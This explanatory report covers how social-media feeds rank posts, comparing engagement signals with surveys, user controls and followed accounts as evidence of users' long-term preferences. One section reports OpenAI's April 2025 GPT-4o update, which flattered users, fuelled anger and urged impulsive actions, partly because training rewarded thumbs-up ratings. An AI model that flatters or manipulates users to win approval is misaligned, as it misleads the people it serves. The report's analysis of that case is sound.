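# Learning What Users Want in the Long Run: Controls, Surveys, Followed Accounts and Whom They Represent

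## How feeds are ranked and which signals they use

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a platform. Facebook's Feed, YouTube's home page and the "For You" feeds on TikTok and X use one, as do many online shops, music services and news apps. These systems choose items mostly by recording what a person clicks, watches and comments on, and inferring which other items are likely to draw the same response.

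People also give more direct evidence of what they want when they mute words, press "not interested", type requests, follow accounts or answer survey questions. This evidence matters because people often click on things that, on reflection, they would rather have skipped. In *Better Feeds*, a report from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms should rely more on signals that are deliberate, effortful, clear and explicitly stated, and they expect the resulting feeds to fit users' aspirations better. Whether a given signal has this effect depends partly on where it enters the ranking process.

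### From millions of items to one screen

Most platforms keep their ranking code secret, but company papers, blog posts and leaked documents describe much the same sequence of steps. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs that sequence from such sources.

Moderation comes first. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage ranks them lower. This step usually treats all users alike.

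Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 that a particular user might want. On platforms where people mainly see posts from accounts they follow, the candidates can be whatever those accounts have posted since the user last logged in. On other platforms, a small, fast model roughly predicts which items the full ranking model would pick. The full model never scores the items dropped at this stage, however much the user would have valued them.

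The ranking stage scores each candidate by the value of showing it to this user now, then sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, which is necessary because ranking scores each item separately, so near-copies of a single story that makes people angry can fill the top of a feed. At the time of that 2022 account, Instagram's Explore page penalized successive posts from the same author, and YouTube had experimented with limiting how many similar videos could appear close together.

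Real systems do not separate these stages cleanly. X (2026) published a description of its system with its code in May. In that description, a component named Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the network for likely matches. Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by authors the user has blocked or muted. The filter for spam and violence runs near the end, after the system has picked its top posts.

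### Kinds of signal

Signals are the data used in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defined the main types after a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action that a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, repost, watch time |
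| Retention | A measure of whether a user actively chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| User control | A setting that governs the ranking or visibility of future items | Follow, block, mute a term, "see less like this" |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the overall experience, or about attitudes in general | "Rate your YouTube experience today" |

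They list one more type, the quality metric, a score that is the same for every viewer, such as an estimate of whether a post is spam.

Some of the boundaries in the table are not obvious. Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement, even though users press the button deliberately, because it does not directly set what the feed will show and because other people can see it. Following an account and reporting a post both count as controls, even though a report may not change the feed of the person who files it.

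Controls and surveys also reach different people. Anyone can use a control in the interface, and some users do so far more than others. For a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask, typically by randomly sampling users and items. Surveys yield much less data, but the most active users do not dominate the sample.

### The value model

The formula that turns predictions into a ranking score is the value model. On most large platforms its core is a weighted sum of probabilities. A simple version with one survey term looks like this:

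score = w1 × P(click) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(positive survey answer)

Each P is an estimate for one user and one item, made by a machine-learning model trained on past data. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that these estimates often depend mostly on how often the user has engaged with similar items and how often other users have engaged with this one. The survey term is also a prediction, since almost nobody will have answered a question about that particular post. The weights w1, w2 and w3, by contrast, reflect how much the company thinks a click, a comment or a good survey answer is worth.

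Take two invented posts. Post A reports a quarrel between two celebrities. Post B explains how to fix a leaking tap. Suppose the models make these predictions for one user:

| | P(click) | P(comment) | P(positive survey answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (quarrel) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Post B (tap) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Let a click have weight 1, a comment weight 5 and a positive survey answer weight 0.5. Then:

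- Post A scores 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.90.
- Post B scores 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.65.

The quarrel goes on top. Now raise the survey weight to 2 and leave everything else alone:

- Post A scores 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.20.
- Post B scores 0.15 + 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.55.

The tap post now ranks first, though neither the posts nor the user's habits have changed. The order flips when w3, the weight on the survey term, exceeds 1.125, which is the quarrel post's lead on the engagement terms (0.45) divided by the tap post's lead on the survey term (0.40).

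That division also shows why the quality of the survey prediction matters. If the model's predictions for the two posts were close, at 0.35 for the quarrel and 0.45 for the tap, the weight would have to exceed 4.5 before the order changed. A platform can therefore include survey answers in its formula and still rank almost entirely by engagement.

MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets users set ranking weights with sliders for how "engaging" and how "constructive" posts should be. DiResta and Kramer (2026) show both sliders at 0.50 in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. On most platforms, the company sets the weights. Thorburn and colleagues describe several methods, including varying the weights from user to user and using an algorithm to search for the weights that best serve an overriding goal such as retention. Companies also need to revise the weights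 when the interface changes. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more casual likes, so each like is less informative.

Finding the weights that maximise retention is hard. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but estimates based on them are biased because users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best method.

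Some systems don't use such a simple formula. In an alternative that Moehring and colleagues describe, the platform assigns a value to each type of past behaviour and trains a neural network to predict the total value of showing an item. The company still decides what a click or a follow is worth, but its judgement enters through the training data.

### What X and Facebook have disclosed

X has published the most detailed recent description of a working value model. In May 2026 it listed fifteen actions that its model predicts for each post, including likes, replies, reposts, time spent looking, and following the author. Four of the actions are negative ("not interested", block, mute and report), and none is a survey answer. A post's score is the sum of each action's predicted probability times its weight.

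The weights came out on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main positive ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. X's developers added a note the next day to correct the misreading that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a post has a 4% chance of a like, the like term adds 0.02 to its score. With a report a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract a little over 0.009, less than half as much.

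After computing the sum, the system adjusts scores in two more ways. It cuts the score of each further post by the same author, by half at first and never to less than a quarter of its original value, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. One choice by a user can therefore affect the feed at several points. Muting an author removes that author's posts, and the model also learns from past mutes which other posts might prompt one. Following an account makes its posts candidates for the feed and exempts them from the 0.75 multiplier.

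Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company wants outsiders to audit and criticise the code, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. Auditors should check the date of the weights, because they can change after a release. After the company, then called Twitter, released ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the weights had already changed once.

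Facebook uses surveys to help rank its Feed. In an undated account of how the Feed ranks posts from friends, groups and pages, Meta describes more than 100 prediction models. One uses survey answers to estimate how likely the user is to find a post "worth your time", and Meta combines this estimate with engagement predictions in a single relevance score. Meta sorts its models into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts, and it places this one in the middle group, below predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time. Meta does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how often the survey-based estimate changes the order of posts.

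### Four levels of objective

When a critic says that a platform "maximises engagement" and the company denies it, both may be correct, because a metric can be an objective at four levels. Cunningham and colleagues separate them as follows:

- The company goal is a total that executives watch, such as daily active users or revenue.
- The team goal is usually a difference. Over six to twelve months, the company compares users who received a team's changes with a holdout group that did not.
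- The launch test is an experiment of a week or two that helps decide whether a change goes live.
- The ranking formula contains predictions about single items, such as the probability of a click.

A company may aim for retention but rank by predicted clicks because it believes clicks lead to retention. The goal and the ranking signal can also conflict. In a case published in 2017, YouTube ranked trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months viewing had more than recovered, measured against a holdout group. A launch test of ordinary length would probably have counted the change as a loss.

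An item-level survey can inform a prediction in the ranking formula, as at Facebook. A user-level survey has no obvious place in the formula because its answers do not refer to any item. It can instead be used in a launch test or as a team goal, and two platforms at the 2024 workshop reported using satisfaction surveys in that way.

### Why platforms rank by predicted engagement

Every session produces engagement data, at no extra cost and without interrupting anyone, whereas platforms survey only a small fraction of users. A model that predicts clicks therefore has far more training data than one that predicts survey answers.

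Ranking by engagement also brings people back more than a chronological feed does. In experiments in 2020, switching users to a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper. Time and views don't directly measure retention, but Cunningham, summarising such experiments in 2023, estimated that engagement ranking increases daily active users by between 1% and 9% in the long run.

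Later evidence is consistent with this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement. People who switched this way were also more likely to maintain or increase their use of X, according to a summary by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers.

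These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of ranking by engagement. The feeds that did better were full production systems that used quality scores and many other terms besides predicted clicks and likes, so engagement predictions do not account for all of their advantage. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that a formula with more weight on surveys or controls would do worse.

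Advertising gives platforms another motive to increase engagement. When users spend more time and are more active on a platform, it can sell more advertisements and, as Moehring and colleagues point out, collect more data for targeting them. Cunningham argues that executives would give up a good deal of engagement for lasting growth in daily users, but that companies often give individual teams short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

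## Long-term preferences and how they differ from behaviour

A long-term preference is what a user wants from a platform on reflection and looking ahead, rather than on impulse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) calls the aim of serving such preferences "long-term user value". Its short brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025), which repeats a passage of *Better Feeds*, ties the idea to users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". These aspirations are the user's own, so a feed doesn't meet this standard just by showing people what an expert thinks would be good for them.

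The brief leaves each platform to decide how to measure long-term value. A platform might ask users outright, survey them or predict their survey answers. Moehring and colleagues would even let a platform track daily active use for this purpose, as long as it discloses that it does so. With that much freedom, a platform can easily end up measuring something else. Take a user who wants a video app to help her learn Spanish but mostly watches football clips on it:

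- Her stated preferences are what she tells the platform, for example by typing "more Spanish lessons". They are evidence of her long-term preference, but they can miss it. She may ask for advanced lessons that she can't follow.
- Her satisfaction is how she feels about what she has seen. She may give an evening of football clips five stars and still want the lessons.
- Her well-being is how well her life is going. The lessons may tire and frustrate her, and she may want them anyway.
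- Her retention is whether she keeps coming back. She may return every day for the lessons, for the football or out of habit.

### Four scales for judging a signal

Nobody can observe a long-term preference directly, so a platform has to judge which signals come closest to it. Moehring and colleagues place signals on four scales.

| Scale | What it describes | Examples at the low end | Examples at the high end |
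|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive to deliberative | The user's state of mind | Resharing a link without opening it, liking a video without watching most of it | Long comments, survey answers, bookmarks, user controls |
| Effortless to onerous | The time, attention and steps an action takes | Clicks, reactions, up-votes | Long comments, long surveys, long watch time |
| Inferred to stated | How the platform learns of the preference | Time spent looking, clicks, reshares | User controls, survey answers, keyword searches, purchases, up-votes |
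| Ambiguous to clear | How confidently the platform can say what the signal means | Clicks, likes, comments, watch time, up-votes, purchases, follows | User controls, survey answers, "insightful" buttons, long-term retention |

The scales overlap. For instance, filling in a long survey takes effort, and people seldom do it on impulse. But many signals are high on one scale and low on another. Up-votes and purchases both express a preference, but an up-vote takes a single tap and could mean several things, and some people buy on impulse. Long comments count as deliberative, but Moehring and colleagues point out that people also write them while ranting.

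Moehring and colleagues favour deliberate, effortful signals, but they would let platforms use an impulsive or effortless one if research showed that it predicted long-term preferences better. Their preference for deliberate signals therefore rests on a prediction that evidence could overturn.

### Why behaviour can mislead

The argument against relying on behaviour runs as follows:

1. Platforms treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference.
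2. In the moment, people sometimes do things that they would reject on reflection.
3. Records of clicks and viewing do not show which actions the user would endorse.
4. A platform that ranks by those records will therefore sometimes show people more of what they would rather see less of.
5. The same records will not expose the mistake, because users go on clicking and watching as the platform predicted.

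A platform can fail to make its users happy even when that is its only goal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed mathematically how this can happen in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

They begin with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, while the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

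### The two-selves model

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's actual ones.

The user goes through a series of posts or videos. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

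System 2 gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Every item also has a cost, W, which is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items bring it nothing and still cost W each, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. On average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

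value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items seen while system 2 is still interested, and the second covers the items seen after that. If the total value is negative, system 2 does not open the app.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. System 2 then stays interested for ten items on average and gains a net 0.5 from each. Now let the platform make its content more moreish and change nothing else:

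| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stays away | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see it grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value.

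Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the platform instead finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, so that q rises to about 0.93 while p stays at 0. Sessions again last 14 items, but each session is now worth 7 to the user. The platform therefore cannot tell from length alone whether a 14-item session was worth 7 or 1.

In practice, moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection. To represent this, let v equal 1.5 + p. As p rises from 0 to about 0.68, sessions grow from 10 items to 12 and their value almost doubles, from 5 to 9.7, so engagement is a good guide to value over this range. If the platform raises p further, to about 0.93, sessions reach 24 items but their value falls to zero.

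The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also simplifies by assuming that past use does not strengthen later cravings, the way it does with addictive drugs, and that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. Only data from real feeds can show whether those feeds are more like chips or salad.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

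In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what the algorithm of Twitter (now X) chose with what users said they wanted to see. They ran the study in February 2023 with 806 American users recruited through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

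The algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference compared with the usual spread of answers. For political tweets, they scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. If engagement revealed what people want, the algorithm's choices should have scored clearly higher.

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents.

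Across all topics, ranking by engagement gave people slightly more of what they asked for than ranking by date did, so these results do not show that behaviour is worthless as evidence. But engagement ranking did worse on politics. The chronological feed also had an advantage in this comparison, because all its tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers, kept the top ten and broke ties at random. The new feed was bound to match those answers well, but its content also changed. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-based feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

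A side effect of the improvement was that the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other side, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new feed had no significant effect on how readers felt about either side.

One reading is that people want to hear less from their political opponents, even on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues of groups defined by race and religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Political loyalty may therefore be more deliberate than other kinds of group bias.

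When Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side, the feed became far less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Civil posts by opponents may have been scarce in this test, since about half of the tweets came from the engagement algorithm, and a real platform would have many more posts to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, with 53% under 35 compared with 33%.

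More recent data from X are consistent with this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with users' stated values. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from followed accounts and at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

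Epstein and colleagues also found that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to object. Yet, as Epstein and colleagues point out, the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

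This doesn't fit the effort scale well, since writing a reply usually takes more work than tapping "like". The evidence on behaviour is limited, though, to 961 labelled actions by 149 people. People's general values also differ from what they want in a feed; for example, someone who values tradition may still go to X for jokes.

### How young adults would design a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared what people did in a hurry with what the same people chose when they had time to think. The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. They had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins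 among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they did not engage with high-quality sources more often in the mock feed.

Twenty participants then designed a feed in an interview. Each picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and ranked posts from a set of fifteen for that person. Their rankings were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random orderings were. Participants put reliable sources near the top, and they balanced left-wing and right-wing posts about as evenly as the engagement-ranked feed did.

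That balance differs from what Milli and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks differed. Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see, while the young adults decided what a fictional person ought to see. People may be more willing to choose opposing views for others than to read them themselves.

The study's design also created some of the gap between behaviour and stated preference, because a timer and an instruction to act on instinct encourage impulsive choices, while the coin task encourages careful ones. Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how common the gap is.

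Two participants had a different problem. They wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but did not know which news outlets were reliable, and they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. A platform that asked them only about individual posts would have misread their long-term preference.

### Objections and replies

When asked what they want, people may say what they wish they wanted, or what sounds admirable. Partly for this reason, economists have tended to trust choices over statements. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look good by using coins and fictional users and by avoiding labels such as "divisive content". They still accept that a person's "true" preferences may be impossible to establish.

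The Twitter audit provides some evidence that people weren't answering only to look good. Hostile tweets about political opponents were about as common in the feed built from their answers as in the engagement-based one, and people who cared only about looking good would probably have rejected those tweets.

A sincere request can still be a poor basis for a feed. If a user asks for lectures and then skips every one, she gains nothing from having them in her feed. KGI's definition covers "users' ability to achieve their aspirations", so a platform also needs to check what happens after it grants a request.

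The two-selves model partly supports another objection, that people who keep using a service for years must be getting something out of it. System 2 opens the app only when it expects to gain, so coming back shows that the gain is above zero, but not how large it is. Suppose the user in the earlier table is Ana, and a second user, Ben, gets less from each item (v = 1.3). With p at 0, a visit is worth 5 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Raising p to 0.8 would lower the value of a visit by 4 for each of them. Ben would quit, while Ana would stay for longer sessions that are worth only 1 to her.

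A company that tracks retention would notice that Ben had left, so retention is a better guide than session length. But the company would still miss most of Ana's loss. Many people also open apps out of habit, which makes retention weaker evidence than the model implies. It is therefore odd that Moehring and colleagues list long-term retention as a clear signal.

Favouring long-term preferences may also be paternalistic. Treating reflection as more authentic than impulse is a value judgement, and Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they side with system 2. Someone may spend an evening on silly videos and not regret it, and a platform that replaced those videos with documentaries would be imposing its own taste.

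Kleinberg and colleagues' ideal host still serves some chips and learns which bowls to refill automatically. Many of the young adults in the interviews also wanted some fun, and five of them named entertainment as a value that should guide the feed. Ranking by behaviour is not neutral, because the company decides how much each action counts.

The worry about paternalism depends on whose wishes the platform follows. If a user mutes a topic on Monday and the platform hides it on Friday night, the platform is enforcing her own decision. The worry is more serious if the platform hides the topic because other people said in a survey that they regretted reading about it.

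### When an explicit signal is a short-term one

People who are asked for their opinion do not always give a considered answer. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

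OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a feedback button was part of the cause. In the final phase of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each signal has a weight, much like the terms in a feed's value model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

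Besides the ratings, OpenAI changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The case therefore does not show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but it ranks low on the other scales. People can give one with a single tap and little thought, and it may mean that an answer was correct, useful or merely pleasant. A thumbs-down may be more informative, since OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong.

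OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The results were positive, but these measures captured much the same immediate approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

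### How KGI ranks the evidence

KGI's brief calls user controls and settings the "most robust approach" to understanding long-term value where a platform has such data, though only a fraction of users adopt controls. If users have given no more explicit evidence, the platform can treat the accounts they follow as an indicator of long-term value. Surveys can represent the whole user base, but they usually reach only a small part of it.

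When a platform has neither explicit preferences nor survey answers for a user, KGI considers it reasonable to extrapolate from users who have provided them. These predictions are at least based on what people deliberately said. The brief also suggests that a small group could study the options in depth, and the platform would then apply the group's conclusions to everyone.

KGI wants evidence that individual users, or a representative group of them, have expressed a desire for what the platform recommends. Predicted short-term engagement does not count as such evidence by itself. KGI also treats widespread regret among users as a sign that a design has failed.

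The ranking mentions followed accounts before surveys but does not specify which should prevail when they conflict, such as when a user follows a news outlet and then says in a survey that its posts are not worth her time.

*Better Feeds* is also unclear about how to classify follows. Moehring and colleagues include following an account among user controls, which they rate as clear signals. But in their examples for the four scales, they list follows as ambiguous, because people sometimes follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them.

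## Settings and feedback buttons

A user who mutes a word or presses "not interested" tells the platform directly what she wants less of. Where a platform has such controls, KGI treats them as the most robust evidence of long-term value. How much a platform can learn from them depends on how many people use them, what users mean by pressing them, and whether the feed changes afterwards.

Blocking or muting an author usually removes their posts outright, but pressing "not interested" usually just lowers the scores of similar items, so predicted engagement can outweigh the penalty. For example, under the weights that X published in August 2026, a hypothetical post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to would gain 0.10 from those two terms. The weight on "not interested" is −43.2, so a predicted 0.1% chance of that press would subtract about 0.04. The post would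 rank lower but could still appear, unless the user had muted its author.

### How many people use controls

On most platforms, only a few percent of users actively use any control other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues heard this from most of the companies at their 2024 workshop. A 2022 study of Twitter similarly found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

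Many people do not know that the buttons exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube about four controls. They weighted the answers to match the age and gender of the country's adult YouTube users. The "had used it" column covers only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come from those who had used the control to deal with such recommendations.

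| Control | Knew about it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rating of how well it worked (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, but it had the lowest rating. Fewer people knew about the highest-rated button than about any other.

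These figures for use are far higher than the few percent the platforms reported. At least 122 of the 274 people who passed the survey's attention checks said they had pressed "Not interested" to get rid of an unwanted video. The survey counted anyone who remembered ever doing so, whereas the platforms were describing active use. People who sign up for paid online surveys may also be more comfortable with menus and settings than the average viewer.

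Confusion discourages some people from using these controls. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Smith, Bullen and Huerta, who found that some of YouTube's controls were hard to reach and responded vaguely when pressed. Some users avoided the controls because they did not know what else pressing them might change. Internal Meta documents from 2022, which came out in a court case, describe a similar problem. Young users rarely changed their settings, and in surveys they called trying to change their notification settings "overwhelming".

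Platforms can get more people to use these controls by making them easier to find. Some introduce them when a person signs up, prompt people to use them at certain points in a session, or show them on every item. One company at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold with such methods. In a study of YouTube by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, people were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was visible on the video itself rather than inside a menu.

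If 2% of users had used a control before, a tenfold increase would bring that to 20%, and the other 80% would still have given no signal. The extra presses may also be weaker evidence of what users want, because a more prominent button probably attracts more casual dismissals.

### What an untouched setting shows

Most people never change a setting, so a platform shouldn't treat the default as their choice. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two ways of letting people hide like counts. When users had to turn hiding on, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Cunningham and colleagues quote the figures from a lawsuit that Massachusetts brought against the company in 2023.

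If the two sets of users were otherwise alike, the figures imply roughly this:

- Just under 1% of users hide like counts whichever default they start with.
- About 65% show like counts whichever default they start with.
- About 34% keep the default, whatever it is.

When like counts are visible by default, more than 99% of accounts show them. About a third of those accounts belong to people who would have left the counts hidden if they had started that way. When counts are hidden by default, only about one in fifty of the accounts with hidden counts belongs to someone who would have hidden them if they had started visible.

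People who keep the default may not care, may not know they can change it, or may have meant to change it and forgotten. An untouched setting looks the same in all these cases, so it is weak evidence of any preference.

The 65% who changed a setting far outnumber the few percent who use feed controls. This may be because people notice at once when like counts are missing but can't see the posts that a different feed setting would have brought them. Low use of feed controls therefore does not show that people are content with their feeds.

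American regulators have begun to use default settings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by a coalition of states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively. As part of the settlement, Meta also agreed to hide like counts by default for teenagers. If teenagers respond as the users in the 2021 document did, the share whose like counts are hidden will rise from under 1% to about a third.

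The settlement handles recommendations differently, because teenagers get a chronological feed without them only if they choose it. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, calls this feed the settlement's most significant means of reducing compulsive use but objects that it is not the default.

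Instagram scheduled an option for December 2026 that lets US teenagers turn off algorithmic recommendations. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Home and Reels feeds that show only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this feed the default. If teenagers opt out at the rate Twitter's users did, at least nine in ten will keep the recommendations, but the like-count figures are a reason not to conclude that all of those teenagers want them.

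### What a press means

Someone who presses "not interested" may have already seen the video, dislike its creator, be tired of the subject or find it offensive. Each reason calls for a different change to the feed. KGI rates controls as deliberative, but that description fits a list of muted words better than a quick tap on a button.

Facebook found that quick taps were useful all the same. It used what it called "lightweight negative feedback", such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, in a model named p(dislike). As the name suggests, the model estimates how likely a user is to dislike a post, and Facebook added it to the ranking. According to an internal analysis from 2022, the change had these effects compared with a control group:

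- Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%.
- Ratings of posts as helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%.
- Ratings of posts as leading to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%.
- The prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

The gains are modest, but they are good evidence because they come from a separate measure. Facebook showed that a ranking informed by presses of the X led to fewer presses and also did better when the company asked people about the posts.

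Facebook's users rarely pressed the buttons, giving about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, so most of the benefit probably came from predictions about people who had not pressed anything. This supports using controls as training data for a whole user base. It does not test KGI's stronger claim that a control reveals what the person who used it wants in the long run, because the surveys covered posts and not how people felt months later.

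Facebook also added up the negative reactions that each account received. When these came from diverse users, they were a good sign of low-quality content. Ranking with this measure changed survey answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Diversity probably helps because a post that only one political camp rejects may simply express the other camp's view.

Cunningham and colleagues report that negative feedback can be as useful as likes and shares for predicting the quality of a post or how people will answer a survey about it. This fits badly with the idea that effort makes a signal valuable, because clicking an X takes no more effort than clicking "like" but appears to provide information that a like does not.

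### Presses aimed at other people's feeds

When a platform uses one person's button presses to rank posts for others, people have a reason to press strategically. A 2019 study of Twitter found users reporting tweets and accounts, and dismissing posts, to help themselves or a cause. A group that organises such reports can lower the ranking of a post that most readers would have been happy to see.

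Platforms respond by capping or normalising the signals. For example, a platform could limit how far reports can lower a post's score, so that reports after the fiftieth have no further effect. Or it could divide the weight of each person's reports by the number they usually file, so that someone who reports a hundred posts a week has no more influence in total than someone who reports one.

Some platforms have also explored giving each user a trust score. A report from a trusted user might lower a post's ranking immediately, while a report from anyone else would go to a human reviewer. The scores can also help identify people who take part in coordinated campaigns. LinkedIn said in 2023 that it used reports to decide which posts its reviewers should look at first, so a false report there can waste a reviewer's time without necessarily lowering the post's ranking.

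These defences can also discount legitimate reports. Someone being harassed by strangers may have good reason to file dozens in a day, and a formula that discounts frequent reporters would give hers less weight.

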